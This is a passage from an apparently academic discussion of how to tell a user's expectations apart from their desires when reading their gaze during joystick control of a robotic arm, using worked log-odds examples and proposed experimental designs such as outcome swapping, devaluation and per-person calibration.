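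Suppose that $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 1.39, and that a user thinks the arm will go left with probability 0.8 but values the right-hand cup 1 unit more than the left-hand one. The first term is $\log 4$, or 1.39, and the second is −1.39. They cancel, so the user looks at each cup half the time. An observer who assumed that gaze showed only expectation would conclude that the user thought left and right were equally likely, and observing more looks would make the observer more confident in that wrong conclusion.

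With the same values of $a$ and $b$, a user who looks left 80% of the time might have any of these combinations of expectation and desire:

| Probability the user gives to the arm going left | Extra value of the left-hand cup |
|---|---|
| 0.94 | −1 |
| 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 2 |

Adding data on choices does not automatically help. Suppose a user has no idea whether the stick is reversed and values the left-hand cup by 1 more than the right-hand cup. They push left and right equally often, because either push seems equally likely to work, and they look left 80% of the time because they want that cup. An observer who assumes that $b$ is zero, and considers only the looks that follow a push to the right, will wrongly infer that the user gives a probability of 0.8 to the stick being reversed. The observer will also wrongly infer that the user does not care which cup they get, since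 someone with that belief and a preference would push one way more often than the other.

### Experiments that could separate the two

The equation suggests several ways to do better. They all break the usual connection between what a person expects and what they want.

An experimenter can separate expectation from desire by making the likely outcome an unwanted one. If the right-hand cup is the better one and the user still looks left more than half the time, $p$ must be above 0.5, as long as $a$ is positive and $b$ is not negative, whatever their exact values. A look at the right-hand cup would show nothing, because either expectation or desire could have caused it. The unwanted outcome should be dull, such as an empty cup, rather than alarming, because people may look at things they fear, as the user who steered away from a vase did, and $b$ would then be negative.

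Swapping the two cups while keeping the arm's behaviour the same reverses the effect of desire but not that of expectation, so we can estimate the size of each effect as well as its direction. In the example where the two cancelled, the user looked left half the time, which is a log-odds of 0. With the better cup on the left, they would look left 94% of the time, a log-odds of 2.77. The average of the two log-odds, 1.39, is the part due to expectation, and if $a$ is 1 it converts back to the probability of 0.8. Half the difference, also 1.39, is the part due to desire.

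The experimenter can also tell the user which way to push the stick. The user's expectation about where the arm will go then changes with the direction of the push, but the cup they want stays where it is. The user who had no idea about the stick would look left 80% of the time after either push. One who thought it 80% likely to be reversed, and did not care about the cups, would look left 80% of the time after a push to the right and 20% after a push to the left. Such comparisons are hard to make when users choose which way to push, since the user who pushes right nine times in ten rarely pushes left.

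A further step is to make the viewing purely passive, for example by showing the user a recording of someone else pushing the stick, with the arm hidden. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that desire would then affect the eyes less. But people who only watch have less reason to look ahead, so $a$ may fall along with $b$.

Devaluation measures $b$ directly. If the user drinks until they no longer want what is in the left-hand cup, and their beliefs about the arm stay the same, any change in the log-odds of looking left is $b$ times the change in value. Finding no change is informative only if the measurement is precise. Suppose a user looks left on 80 of 100 occasions both before and after drinking. The 95% confidence interval for the change in log-odds runs from about −0.69 to 0.69, so the loss of desire could still have halved the odds of looking left.

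Devaluation after training would also miss the effect of past desire that the snack experiments and the work of Le and colleagues suggest. An experimenter could detect this effect by training some people when they are thirsty and others when they are not, then testing everyone in the same state. If those who learned while thirsty look more at the place where the drink used to appear, their gaze still reflects their earlier desire.

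Another approach is to accept that $b$ is not zero and calibrate both $a$ and $b$ for each person. The experimenter tells the user that the arm will go left with a probability of 0.8 and makes the cups identical. If the user looks left 73% of the time, $a$ is about 0.72. The experimenter then makes the two directions equally likely and the left-hand cup more valuable by 1. If the user looks left 62% of the time, $b$ is about 0.49. Suppose the same user then watches an unfamiliar arm, with the right-hand cup more valuable by 1, and looks left 60% of the time. Without the calibration, the observer would estimate that the user expects the arm to go left with a probability of 0.6, rather than 0.78.

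To make that correction, the observer has to know how much better the right-hand cup is for this user. They could measure this with a joystick the user has already mastered, since the user's beliefs about that joystick are not in doubt. But $a$ and $b$ may change with tiredness, practice or the layout of the table, and a user may not fully believe the probabilities they are told.

None of these designs tests whether the belief that guides a user's gaze also guides their actions. An experimenter can test this by estimating the belief from gaze, then using it to predict choices that were not used in the estimate. Suppose a user's gaze indicates that they assign a probability of 0.8 to the stick being reversed, and the experimenter now offers a reward that makes the right-hand cup worth 3 more than the left-hand one. By the softmax rule, the user should push left about 86% of the time. If they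 mostly push right, either different beliefs guide their gaze and their actions, or the estimate from gaze was wrong.
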